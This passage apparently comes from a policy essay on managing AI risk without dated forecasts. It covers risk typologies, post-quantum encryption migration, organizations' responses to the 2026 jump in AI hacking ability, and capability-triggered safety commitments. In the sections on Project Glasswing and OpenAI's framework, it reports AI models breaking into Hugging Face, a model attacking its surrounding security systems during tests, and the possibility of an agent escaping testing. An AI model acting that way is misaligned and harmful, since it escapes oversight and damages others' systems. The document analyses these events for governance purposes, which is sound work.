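Parson also warns that knowledge of these systems is poorest just after a major change. Boeing's 737 MAX later provided an example. It had new software, which was the part of the aircraft pilots had the least experience with. Engineers had left out the usual backup, so a single faulty sensor could cause the software to push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the rest.

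An AI product can change like this every few months. A hospital can copy aviation's backups and near-miss reports, but it will never have decades of experience with one model. After each update, it again faces some of the unknowns that aviation spent years removing.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that a modified microbe could escape from a laboratory and spread, while others thought this very unlikely. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most. Researchers met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss how to resume the work, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The experiments went ahead under tighter laboratory rules, and the feared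 catastrophe did not happen.

Nobody had a useful forecast. According to Parson, experts could not agree whether the danger deserved serious attention, and comparisons with better-understood processes set only very weak limits on how likely a catastrophe might be. The biologists treated this disagreement as a reason to pause. Researchers can also easily reverse a pause if they decide they were too cautious.

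Parson thinks the pause was possible because scientific research is unusually easy to control. Public agencies paid for much of the work and could attach conditions to their grants, and their decisions influenced privately funded researchers too. The scientists belonged to a small community and could argue in detail without much inflammatory language. US agencies used their control over funding again in the 2010s to suspend support for experiments that could make dangerous influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals.

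AI companies had none of these features when the Future of Life Institute asked them to pause in March 2023, and no leading company did. They were privately funded and competing for customers, and no agency could pressure them by withholding grants.

### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Secure websites, payments and software updates depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the most widely used of these problems. Nobody has built one powerful enough or knows when someone will. NIST nevertheless began a public search for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards for "post-quantum" encryption in August 2024.

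Governments then set deadlines. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order giving US agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to have a plan by 2028, upgrade high-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035 (Quinn, 2026, *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul*).

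Encryption has to be replaced before a quantum computer can break it, because such a machine could also decrypt data collected years earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for deciding when to act. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until somebody can break it. If x + y is greater than z, the organization has started too late to protect all its data.

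Suppose a hospital must keep its patients' records private for 30 years and needs seven years to replace its encryption. It can safely delay only if a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is more than 37 years away. It should start now whether that computer is ten or 25 years away, so a very rough forecast is enough.

The plan met a surprise on November 16, 2026, when Anthropic showed several cryptographers mathematical results from its research with an AI model. The results concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which are the basis of two of NIST's new standards. Those standards use lattices with extra structure, which makes the encryption more efficient but may give an attacker more to exploit. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, explains that Anthropic found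 a way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure. As keys get longer, the difficulty of the new attack grows much more slowly than anyone had expected. At the key lengths in use, it would still need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach.

The cryptographers advised organizations to continue switching to new encryption, since a quantum computer would break their current encryption much more easily. They also recommended combining methods that rely on different kinds of mathematics, and building systems so that staff can replace any one method quickly, which fits Collingridge's case for keeping technology easy to change.

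On December 2, US security agencies said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration. It was not clear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's results. Major technology companies backed the call in a joint statement, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Regulators are also pressing banks to migrate earlier, which Quinn says could cost them billions of dollars.

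NIST started its search for new encryption methods because of quantum computers, but the results are also useful against advances in codebreaking by AI. In both cases, an organization has to find out where it uses encryption and be able to replace it, and it can do that work without knowing what will break the old method. Most of the migration has not happened yet, so it is too soon to call it a success. The 2035 deadline is also safe only if no quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives much earlier.

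### Parson's six types of risk

Parson explains why some risks are easier to manage than others by considering how much people know about a risk separately from how much they can control it. His article describes three types of risk that governments have managed fairly well and three that they have struggled with more.

| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
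| Familiar way of causing harm, even if the technology is new | Exhaust fumes, industrial waste | Good | Slow, but catches up | Good |
| Rare failure of a complex system with built-in precaution | Aviation, nuclear power | Limited | Strong | Good |
| Possible catastrophe from scientific research | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Very poor | Very strong | Good so far |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, damage to the ozone layer | Poor at first | Weak, because industries already depend on the product | Slow and contentious |
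| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement | Poor | Scattered among many users | Difficult |
| Loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI | Poor, because one name covers many risks | Often aimed at the wrong target | Difficult |

Even successful regulation usually came late. As Parson puts it, "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first." Cleaning them up afterwards worked because the number of cars grew gradually and the air could recover.

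He expects newly discovered ways of causing harm to predict trouble better than new technologies do. For example, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer were already in wide use when scientists worked out their effect in the 1970s. Scientists could reasonably doubt the discovery at first, and companies that sold the chemicals had a strong incentive to prolong that doubt.

Encryption belongs with the familiar risks, because mathematicians knew exactly how a quantum computer would break it decades before anyone could build one. Drug laws are harder to classify. Cychlorphine affects the body in a familiar way, so by Parson's reasoning governments should have found it fairly easy to control. They didn't, because drug sellers change the chemistry of their products to avoid regulation, a problem that doesn't arise with exhaust fumes. His six types take little account of opponents who study the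 rules to find a way around them. Hackers do this too, so familiarity with a risk should help a security team less than it helps an air-quality regulator.

### Luck and hindsight

Parson is cautious about the research cases. The experts who assessed recombinant DNA may have judged the risk well, or they may have known so little that the assessment was a kind of ritual, after which they took a dangerous step and were lucky.

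We cannot tell from the record which of these possibilities is true. Scientists went ahead with recombinant DNA and with particle colliders, which a few experts had feared could destroy the Earth, and nothing terrible happened. But even if each decision had carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, there would have been a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe both times. The colliders are a particularly poor test of anyone's judgment, because a catastrophe would have left nobody to record it. Aviation's record is much better evidence, since airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year.

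The choice of cases is another weakness, because Parson knew how each had turned out before he sorted them into types. Anyone looking for a rule that explains six outcomes will probably find one. He says the types overlap and does not present them as a complete classification. A proper test would start with a list of new technologies, rate people's knowledge and control before any serious harm occurred, and wait to see which ones went badly. A few well-known cases cannot show how often regulation keeps up, or whether the pause on recombinant DNA would have worked for a technology with more money invested in it. They do show that control is possible without a dated forecast, since NIST's standards exist and airliners have backup systems.

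### Where AI belongs

Parson classes AI as a loosely defined technology. He says that when one name covers many different things, debates tend to become polarized or turn into arguments over definitions. Lawmakers may also write rules that cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, or that researchers can soon find ways around, as they did with early attempts to ban cloning.

Among AI risks, a present-focused programme is best suited to something like a biased triage tool, which does harm in a familiar way that a hospital can measure. An AI hacker mostly exploits the same kinds of flaws as human hackers, so defenders know many of the remedies, though they face an attacker that adapts. The harm from a companion chatbot depends on how a lonely teenager responds to it. The programme is worst suited to an agent that escapes during testing, which is the closest of these risks to the recombinant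 DNA case but lacks the public grants and small community that made a pause possible there.

In line with this reasoning, the Commission's 2021 draft divided AI by use, but that division failed for general-purpose models, which have many uses. Regulators should probably divide AI by risk and expect to revise the categories, since an update can move a product from one to another.

For the harder types, Parson recommends more speculation, but with discipline. Officials should ask how people might want to use a new capability and discuss the uncertainty openly, ideally with numbers. They should sometimes impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, then tighten or loosen them as they learn. He would also give technical bodies more authority to decide what the rules cover, so they can act without waiting for a legislature. He admits that this makes regulation less democratic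 and raises questions about how to hold those bodies accountable.

A hospital can do most of this without a new law. Its managers could adopt a temporary rule that no AI agent may change a patient's appointment unless a staff member confirms it, and schedule a review of the results for three months later. If the rule is too strict, the hospital will have lost some convenience for one quarter.

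## How did organizations cope with the 2026 jump in AI hacking ability?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of trend at hacking. Banks, software companies and governments had little time to experiment and had to respond with the staff, records and plans they already had. The rest of the year was therefore a test of how much ordinary security work helps against a capability jump.

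### From April to November

Anthropic feared that Claude Mythos Preview would make large AI-driven attacks more likely in 2026, Nolan (2026) reported on the day of the launch. The company therefore limited access to the roughly 50 organizations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also promised $4 million to open-source security groups (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*).

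Project Glasswing was based on a forecast. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a leaked draft in which Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A partner that rushed to fix its software before then was relying on Anthropic's forecast, even if it made none of its own.

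| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| May 13 | The press reports a warning to banks from the European Central Bank (ECB) | 36 |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing | 56 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use | 63 |
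| June 12 | The US Commerce Department forces two Anthropic models off the market | 66 |
| July 1 | The two models return | 85 |
| July 7 | The ECB asks banks for a plan | 91 |
| October 31 | The banks' plans are due | 207 |
| November 19 | UK regulators publish draft guidance and advice on AI | 226 |

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days after that, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System," October 2026).

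A government can evidently act within days against a model that only its developer can supply, though not against an open-weight one. But the order suspended all access, so any security team that had begun checking its own software with either model lost it overnight for 19 days. Such a team needs an older method of checking its software to fall back on.

### Old advice at a faster pace

In May, Frank Elderson, a senior ECB bank supervisor, said that euro-area banks had no access to Mythos Preview but that this was "not an excuse for inaction", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). His colleague Claudia Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, then gave the chief executives of the largest banks until October 31 to send her a plan. She wrote that the new models made existing risks arrive much faster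 and on a larger scale, but did not bring entirely new ones.

Most of what she recommended was familiar.

| Familiar practice | What Buch wanted banks to add |
|---|---|
| Keeping a list of systems | Include suppliers' software and open-source components, so that staff know what to fix first |
| Installing security updates (patches) | Prepare for more of them, more often, with enough staff to do the work |
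| Dividing up the network | Assume that attackers will get past the outer defences |
| Checking suppliers | Find out whether they can patch quickly, and write this into contracts |
| Backups and recovery drills | Rehearse fast attacks in large numbers, and the loss of a cloud provider |

Buch also encouraged banks to use AI in their defences, the main step that a bank with good ordinary security might not already have taken. She said the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act remained valid. The EU adopted that law in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its requirements for testing, backups and incident handling did not depend on predicting AI hackers.

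British regulators could also reuse earlier work. In May, the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on the most capable AI models. They told firms to read advice on recovering from cyberattacks that the regulators had published in October 2025. That advice came mainly from what large, complex firms were already doing (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The best of these firms judged an attack by how long it lasted and by the value and volume of the business it disrupted. A firm can use these measures whether the attacker is a person or an AI system.

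So present-focused work gave supervisors something useful to recommend within weeks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because supervisors tend to recommend what they already supervise. The FCA and its partners also wrote that firms that had underinvested in the basics were likely to become increasingly exposed. That prediction is plausible, but neither their statement nor Buch's letter compares how firms with good and bad security had fared.

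Buch's letter also suggests that many banks had not finished their ordinary work. She told them to promptly address weaknesses that ECB supervisors had already found, some of them in a 2024 stress test. Identifying flaws does not prepare a bank if it has no plan to fix them.

The plans were due nearly seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. Based on the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models lag, an open model might match Mythos Preview between August and November. Banks might therefore already need the safeguards when the plans describing them were due. But Buch told banks to start immediately, and some may have finished much of the work before October.

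### What a shorter warning does to a monthly routine

Supervisors mostly wanted firms to do familiar things faster. In November, UK regulators said advanced AI could let attackers exploit a flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The regulators wanted firms to look for weaknesses continuously instead of periodically.

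Suppose a hospital installs security updates every 30 days, and fixes come out at random times in between. If attackers need more than 30 days after a fix comes out to exploit the flaw, the hospital always installs the fix in time. If they need only three days, they can exploit nine in ten flaws before the hospital fixes them, and the average flaw stays open to attack for about 12 days. The hospital's routine hasn't changed, and its incident log may still be empty. Weekly updates would cut the average to about one day.

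Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences* reports that the European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for threats to the EU's whole financial system, warned of an even sharper change, with response times shrinking from days to minutes. The board and the UK regulators were probably describing different intervals. The difference matters to a hospital, because it can get much faster at installing updates but cannot install one within minutes of a warning. To respond that quickly, it needs staff or software that can disconnect a system at once.

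The UK regulators' November advice on AI was not binding. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the regulators published it alongside draft guidance on cyberattacks in general, which explained how existing rules applied and added no new ones. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that more rules should not always be the response. That is reasonable if the existing rules require the right things. But the advice came more than seven months after Mythos Preview, so a firm that waited for it would have gone through seven or eight monthly rounds of updates first.

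### More flaws than people could fix

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said progress was now limited by people's ability to check, report and fix all the flaws, rather than by finding them. Techzine's *Anthropic’s Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* gives figures for 23,019 findings of all kinds.

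| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 |
| Findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Findings that outside security firms had checked | 1,752 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed | 530 |
| Disclosed high or critical flaws that had a fix | 75 |

The outside firms confirmed about 91% of the reported flaws they checked, but only one in seven of the serious flaws disclosed had a fix. The Cloud Security Alliance, which counts disclosures differently, found that open-source maintainers had confirmed fixes for 97 of 1,596 flaws, or 6%.

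Techzine adds that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Since the project was more than six weeks old, one in seven seems low. Many of the reports may have been only days old. The average may also cover only flaws that were already fixed, which would leave out the slow ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the numbers "weird" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details behind them. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

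Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A volunteer who can fix one serious flaw every two weeks gains little from receiving twenty at once, and may struggle to decide which to fix first. Using AI to search for flaws helps most when the software's maintainers have the staff to fix what it finds.

One view is that defenders were already falling behind and Mythos Preview only sped this up. Suppose a bank's security team learns of 12 serious flaws a month and fixes ten. Its backlog grows by two a month, which managers may tolerate for years. If a better model triples the number of flaws the team learns of, the backlog grows by 26 a month, and managers can no longer ignore the staff shortage they already had.

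One view is that a forecast of AI hacking would have made little difference, because organizations were already behind on work they knew about. The weaknesses left over from the ECB's 2024 stress test support this view, as does the state of many older systems. Geller (2026) points out in *‘What the hell is going on?’* that businesses will struggle to upgrade these systems as AI keeps finding flaws in them.

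But Firefox's developers fixed nearly 17 times as many security flaws in April as in January, which suggests that a well-staffed project with control over its own code can speed up a great deal. A bank that knows about 100 flaws in its systems is also better off than one that has the same 100 flaws but doesn't know about them, provided that it fixes the worst of them before attackers find them too. In July, the Bank of England said it was unclear whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*.

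### What organizations lacked

Access to the model depended partly on where an organization was and what it did. In the same week that Elderson spoke about European banks without access, Reuters reported that large US banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had included few organizations from health care, power or water. It tried to correct this in June by choosing new partners from those industries in more than 15 countries.

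Even then, only about 200 organizations had access, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need it. This is less unfair than it looks, because when Microsoft fixes Windows, every hospital that uses Windows can install the fix, whether or not the hospital has access itself. But a hospital with an outdated scheduling system from a small supplier gets no such fix, because nobody has searched that system for flaws. Its own staff would have to notice that the system had been missed, which they can do only if it is on their list of systems.

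The UK regulators warned that access to advanced AI does not automatically improve a firm's defences, partly because a model can give different answers when it checks the same system twice, so people have to confirm the results. In their survey with the Financial News figures, 64% of respondents said that patching had gained more management attention than any other area because of the new models. Paying more attention takes managers little effort, and the 64% figure does not measure how many firms hired anyone.

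To ease the shortage of staff, Buch postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider delaying some inspections, so that banks could move people to more urgent work. A responsible-AI team could do the same for a hospital by deciding beforehand which reports and routine reviews it would drop in an emergency, so that staff don't have to do them while handling the emergency.

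Lack of authority was also a problem. Installing an urgent update may mean taking a booking system offline during working hours, and a security manager who must wait for a monthly committee cannot do it in time. Buch asked banks to make room for emergency changes in their procedures and supplier contracts. The UK regulators wanted boards to treat cyberattacks as a risk to the whole business and to check that defences work during an incident, not only on paper. The regulators also wanted people who oversee AI tools to be able to change the outcome. The doctors who reviewed the biased triage tool's scores had that power and hardly used it, so people in that role also need some reason to think the software might be wrong.

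Few of the firms seem to have refused to think ahead. In the same survey, 88% expected AI hacking to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, which is a forecast, though a loose one. It would be more useful to know how many had expected this in March.

### The outages of November

Between November 11 and 17, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault also caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years, according to the Associated Press in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes..." (November 2026). Many people suspected an attack.

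At a congressional hearing on November 18, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the computer failures were not an attack organized by a foreign power. The FBI's deputy director said his agents had found no evidence of malicious activity behind any of them. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that both men and the homeland security secretary pointed to new AI capabilities, ageing equipment and an increase in updates. No one found a link between the failures. Large computer systems break fairly often, so unrelated failures will sometimes fall in the same week.

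The connection with patching is clearest in the November 17 outage of an internal system that NSA staff use to share classified information, covered in ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton linked the failure to patching of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The Associated Press describes this patching as part of a wider rush to fix flaws that AI has found. Given Clayton's explanation, a hurried update is the likely cause, though an update planned for months can also break a system.

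If the rush was to blame, the damage in this case came from the defence. Suppose one round of updates in 200 causes a serious failure. A hospital could then expect a serious failure about every 17 years if it updates monthly, or about every four years if it updates weekly. Weekly updates may still be much the better choice, and smaller updates may fail less often. But the hospital should practise undoing a bad update before it starts updating more often, and its wards should know how to keep working during a failure.

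This problem was foreseeable. According to UK Finance (2026), a banking trade body, the Bank of England's July report had signalled that the new models could shorten the time for fixing flaws and increase the risk of disruption. The report gave no date, but a manager who read it in July still had four months to rehearse a failed update.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has since said that the government will ask companies to share more information about large patches before they take effect. Clayton told the public to expect more disruption from updates to AI models and computing systems (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*).

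### Ordinary security or borrowed time?

One measure of whether organizations coped is the number of cyber incidents they reported. UK financial firms reported 38 to the FCA in October 2026, 52% more than in May 2025, the previous peak in 18 months, which implies about 25 incidents then. But *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* (Seers, 2026) gives a higher figure of 49 for June 2023, when criminals exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer product that many firms used. A single flaw in popular software can therefore cause a larger spike than any in 2026, even without the use of AI.

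News also broke in early November that thieves had taken about €100 million from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa and $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Seers attributes neither theft to AI. Attacks were increasing and some were very costly, but these figures do not show how much of the increase came from the April jump. In October, the FCA warned that firms' existing controls could not keep up with the risks (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*).

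If the jump did less damage than people feared in April, ordinary security may be the reason. No disaster followed the wide release of GPT-5.5, and installing updates, dividing up networks and keeping good backups make an organization harder for both human and AI hackers to attack. Firms adopted these measures because of past attacks, so present-focused security would then deserve most of the credit.

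The other explanation is that Anthropic's restraint gave defenders time. How much time depends on which model attackers would have needed. GPT-5.5 arrived after 16 days, roughly the time it takes to fix one serious flaw. Fable 5 arrived after nine weeks, but its safeguards were meant to stop attackers from using its full abilities. An unrestricted open model might have taken until November. So the head start was between two weeks and seven months. It helped only the defenders who used it, and by late May most of the serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed were still unfixed.

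Both explanations can be partly right, because extra time helps an organization more if it has enough staff to use it. Attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new tools, although Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that slow adoption by attackers offers much protection. The evidence is thin, but the dates suggest to me that restraint mattered most in the spring, before other capable models spread, and that ordinary security mattered more as the year went on.

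Better data could show whether ordinary security or early access to Mythos Preview protected organizations more. Researchers would need to know how quickly each organization installed updates before April, whether it had early access, and how many attacks on it succeeded afterwards. If ordinary security was what protected them, organizations that patched quickly should have done well even without access. If early access mattered more, they should have done worse than equally careful organizations that had it. It would be fairer to compare organizations that joined Project Glasswing in June with similar ones that joined later than to compare its first partners with everyone else, because Apple and Microsoft, two of those first partners, already had excellent security.

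Investigators could also record which flaw an attacker used in each successful break-in and how long a fix had been available. If most of the fixes were months old, ordinary patching would have prevented most of the attacks, and a head start for selected companies would have made little difference. Failed attempts would be just as informative, but only if organizations log them. An attempt to exploit a flaw that a Glasswing partner had fixed three weeks earlier, for example, would be evidence that the head start worked.

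The June withdrawal of two of the most capable models lasted only 19 days, which was too short to be much use as a natural experiment. At 25 to 38 incidents a month, UK financial firms would have reported only about 16 to 24 in that time, too few to distinguish a modest change from chance. Firms also often discover a break-in weeks after it happens.

A planned Bank of England exercise may provide some evidence on security practices. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that cyber and operational risks have risen significantly and that open-weight models have kept improving. The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). If firms face the same simulated attack, the Bank can see whether those with better asset lists and more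 recent recovery drills restore their services sooner. The exercise cannot show whether Anthropic's restraint gave firms more time to prepare, because the simulation gives no firm a head start.

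## Can commitments triggered by capability tests replace forecasts?

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests, before anyone had used it in an attack. A developer can promise to act this way by naming a dangerous ability, testing its models for it, and deciding which safeguard it will put in place if a test shows that a model has it. This promise is called an if-then commitment, and the test result or described ability that triggers it is called a capability threshold. An organization that refuses to forecast could still make such a promise, because the promise doesn't depend on when the ability will arrive.

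Anthropic adopted a policy built on if-then commitments in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it wanted a way to handle risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, developers usually apply such a policy by first checking whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they check whether its safeguards are good enough for them to release it or train it further. In theory, this keeps them from paying for safeguards years too early or starting on them too late.

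### How OpenAI used its framework in August 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities in fields such as biology and hacking. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

A model is Critical at hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

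After a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Because of this doubt, staff paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, moved tests into isolated environments, and began to monitor Astra for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent.

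Further tests removed the doubt. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI made a new version from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released it two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

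By then OpenAI had judged its safeguards sufficient. In the company's jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July break-in at Hugging Face, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

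OpenAI released the model 27 days after the alarm. It had been strengthening its hacking safeguards since February, when it released its first model at the High level, and it could hold back its own model while it worked on them.

The framework contained less guidance than this speed suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. In August 2026 staff were still defining the stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

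The clearest halt followed an incident rather than a test result. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The capability threshold was supposed to trigger the slowdown, but OpenAI was partly responding to harm that had already happened.

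### Computing power, ability or risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, on what the model can do, and on how likely it is to cause harm.

| Type of threshold | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The EU's line at 10²⁵ training operations | Easy to measure, and known early | Only loosely related to danger |
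| Capability | OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Closer to danger, and testable | Leaves out who would use the ability and how well their targets are defended |
| Risk | In US aviation, at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours | Measures what people care about | Estimates for AI are highly unreliable |

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a model trained just under the threshold can do what once took nine times as much compute.

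Koessler and her colleagues recommend using compute to identify models that need a closer look, and capability thresholds to make most of the decisions. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set the capability thresholds. That is sensible, but someone then has to estimate how likely harm is at each level of capability, which is the kind of forecast an if-then commitment seemed to avoid.

Capability thresholds also miss some harms altogether. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that thresholds are poorly suited to risks that do not show up in a model's performance, such as risks to fundamental rights. The triage software that overlooked sick Black patients would not have crossed any capability threshold, because it was not especially capable. An organization that adopts if-then commitments still needs its ordinary checks for bias.

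### How many developers have made such promises

The latest count is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from December 2025. It covers the policies of 12 developers.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
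| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

Only six of the 12 policies contained all nine elements: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A threshold is not much use without the other elements. A company that names a dangerous ability but doesn't test for it properly will not know when to act, and a company that has no conditions for stopping may continue anyway.

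METR checked whether each element was present but did not assess its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks for quality and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median score.

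### The forecasts that remain

Developers have to choose which abilities go on the list. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they do this by imagining how an attacker could use a model, with methods that include forecasting studies, expert surveys and simulated attacks. The list therefore reflects what the people involved thought plausible. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns hacking, although Anthropic had held back a model three months earlier because of concerns about hacking.

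A threshold can even contain a forecast. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" that AI is progressing at double the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause. The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the acceleration happens, but only if someone there is willing to predict it.

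The largest forecast concerns how early the alarm should sound. Suppose staff test for the dangerous ability every three months and need six months to build a safeguard. In the worst case, a model crosses the alarm level the day after a test, so nobody notices for three months and the safeguard isn't ready for another six. Staff therefore have to set the alarm level nine months of ordinary progress below the danger level.

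This plan fails if capability jumps. Suppose AI is just short of the alarm level at one test and then makes seven months of progress at once, as it did in hacking in April 2026. It is then two months from the danger level, which it reaches a month before the next test. The safeguard doesn't work until seven months after AI reaches the danger level. To allow for a jump of that size, the alarm level has to be set 16 months of progress below the danger level.

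| Time between tests | Time to finish the safeguard | Margin without a jump | Margin with a 7-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 10 months |

Doing four months of the building early reduces the margin more than testing monthly does. But no amount of testing or building removes the seven months allowed for the jump, and the size of the next jump is a guess.

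Staff also need a trend line to convert a margin in months into the test result that should trigger the alarm. Suppose they think AI becomes dangerous when it can carry out attacks that would take a human expert 20 hours. If the length of such tasks doubles every eight months, a 16-month margin is two doublings, so the alarm should sound at five hours. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it should sound at about 1.9 hours. A team that used the slower figure in early 2026, when the faster one was right, would have thought it had 16 months when it had 9.4. That is enough time for the testing and the building but leaves almost no time for a jump in capability.

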